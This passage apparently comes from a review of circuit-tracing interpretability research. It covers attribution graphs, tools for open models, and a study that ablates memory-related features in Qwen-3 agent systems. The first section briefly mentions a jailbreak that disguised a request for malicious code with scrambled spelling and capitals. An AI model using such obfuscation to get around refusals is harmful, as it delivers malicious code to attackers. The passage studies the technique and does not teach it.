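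The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can explain an answer. The answer to the Jordan prompt depends on the "can't answer" features being weak or inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, and someone who looked only at the graph for "Basketball" could have missed the mechanism.

Error nodes can hide the rest of a circuit. When a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

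### Later tests on open models

Several tools now let other researchers use these methods on open models. *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on models with ready-made transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) helps train cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used feature circuits to study whether models plan a word before they write it, a behaviour Lindsey and colleagues reported in Haiku. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to a Gemma model that also processes images, though human experts still derived the final circuits from the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this manual work by grouping features automatically.

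Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, ran one of the more demanding tests of whether removing features affects recall. They studied systems in which a model stores facts from a user's conversations as text, decides whether to update or delete existing facts, and reads retrieved ones to answer questions. The facts come from conversations rather than the model's weights, so this isn't a direct test of a knowledge circuit.

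The researchers traced features for each operation in four Qwen-3 models. They then multiplied the activations of the features most involved in writing and reading by different factors and ran the whole system on 500 questions. The table gives the resulting fact recall.

| Feature strength | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.540 | 0.838 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
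| Zero | 0.536 | 0.794 | 0.240 | 0.968 |
| Doubled | 0.532 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.932 | 0.794 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.546 | 0.866 | 0.918 | 0.964 |

In the eight-billion-parameter model, removing the features cut recall from 0.900 to 0.240, while changing random features moved it by less than one percentage point. This is strong evidence that the model's recall depended on those features. It was also the only model in which amplifying them consistently helped, though only by two or three points. In the largest model, removing the features slightly improved recall. Mao and colleagues suggest that recall depends on more features in larger models.

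In a separate test in the four-billion-parameter model, ablating ten of the features for writing lowered the probability of the model's expected next token by about 70 percentage points more than ablating random features did. Yet ablating the larger set of features for writing and reading barely affected recall. Perhaps the model began its note with a different word but still recorded the fact. Researchers usually test knowledge circuits by measuring the effect on one token, but even a large effect may be weak evidence that the model can no longer use the information.

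The features could also be necessary without carrying the answer. Writing and reading shared a cluster of features in the late layers. When the researchers copied this cluster's activations from one question to another in the eight-billion-parameter model, 110 of 200 answers changed, but none became the other question's answer. The same kind of swap in the Dallas case had produced "Sacramento". Mao and colleagues conclude that the cluster helps the model use what is in its context rather than storing a particular fact.

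They also used the circuits to diagnose mistakes. For each wrong answer, they ablated the features for each operation in turn and blamed the operation whose removal most reduced the probability of that answer. This identified the faulty operation in 76.2 percent of 193 failures, compared with 73.1 percent for a language model that read a record of the system's steps. The advantage is uncertain because the difference is only about six cases and another language model helped decide which operation was at fault. But the method applies circuits found on correct answers to the model's mistakes, which a test of hallucination should also do.

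Li and Subramani found a trade-off between consistency and specificity with whole components and neurons, and they report preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features don't achieve both either. Ameisen and colleagues had a related difficulty. They took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

Grouping related features by hand can make circuits built from learned features look more consistent, but it also gives the researcher more freedom to choose what counts as the same circuit. For circuits that recall countries' official languages, a fair test would set the grouping rules using half of the countries and apply them unchanged to the rest.
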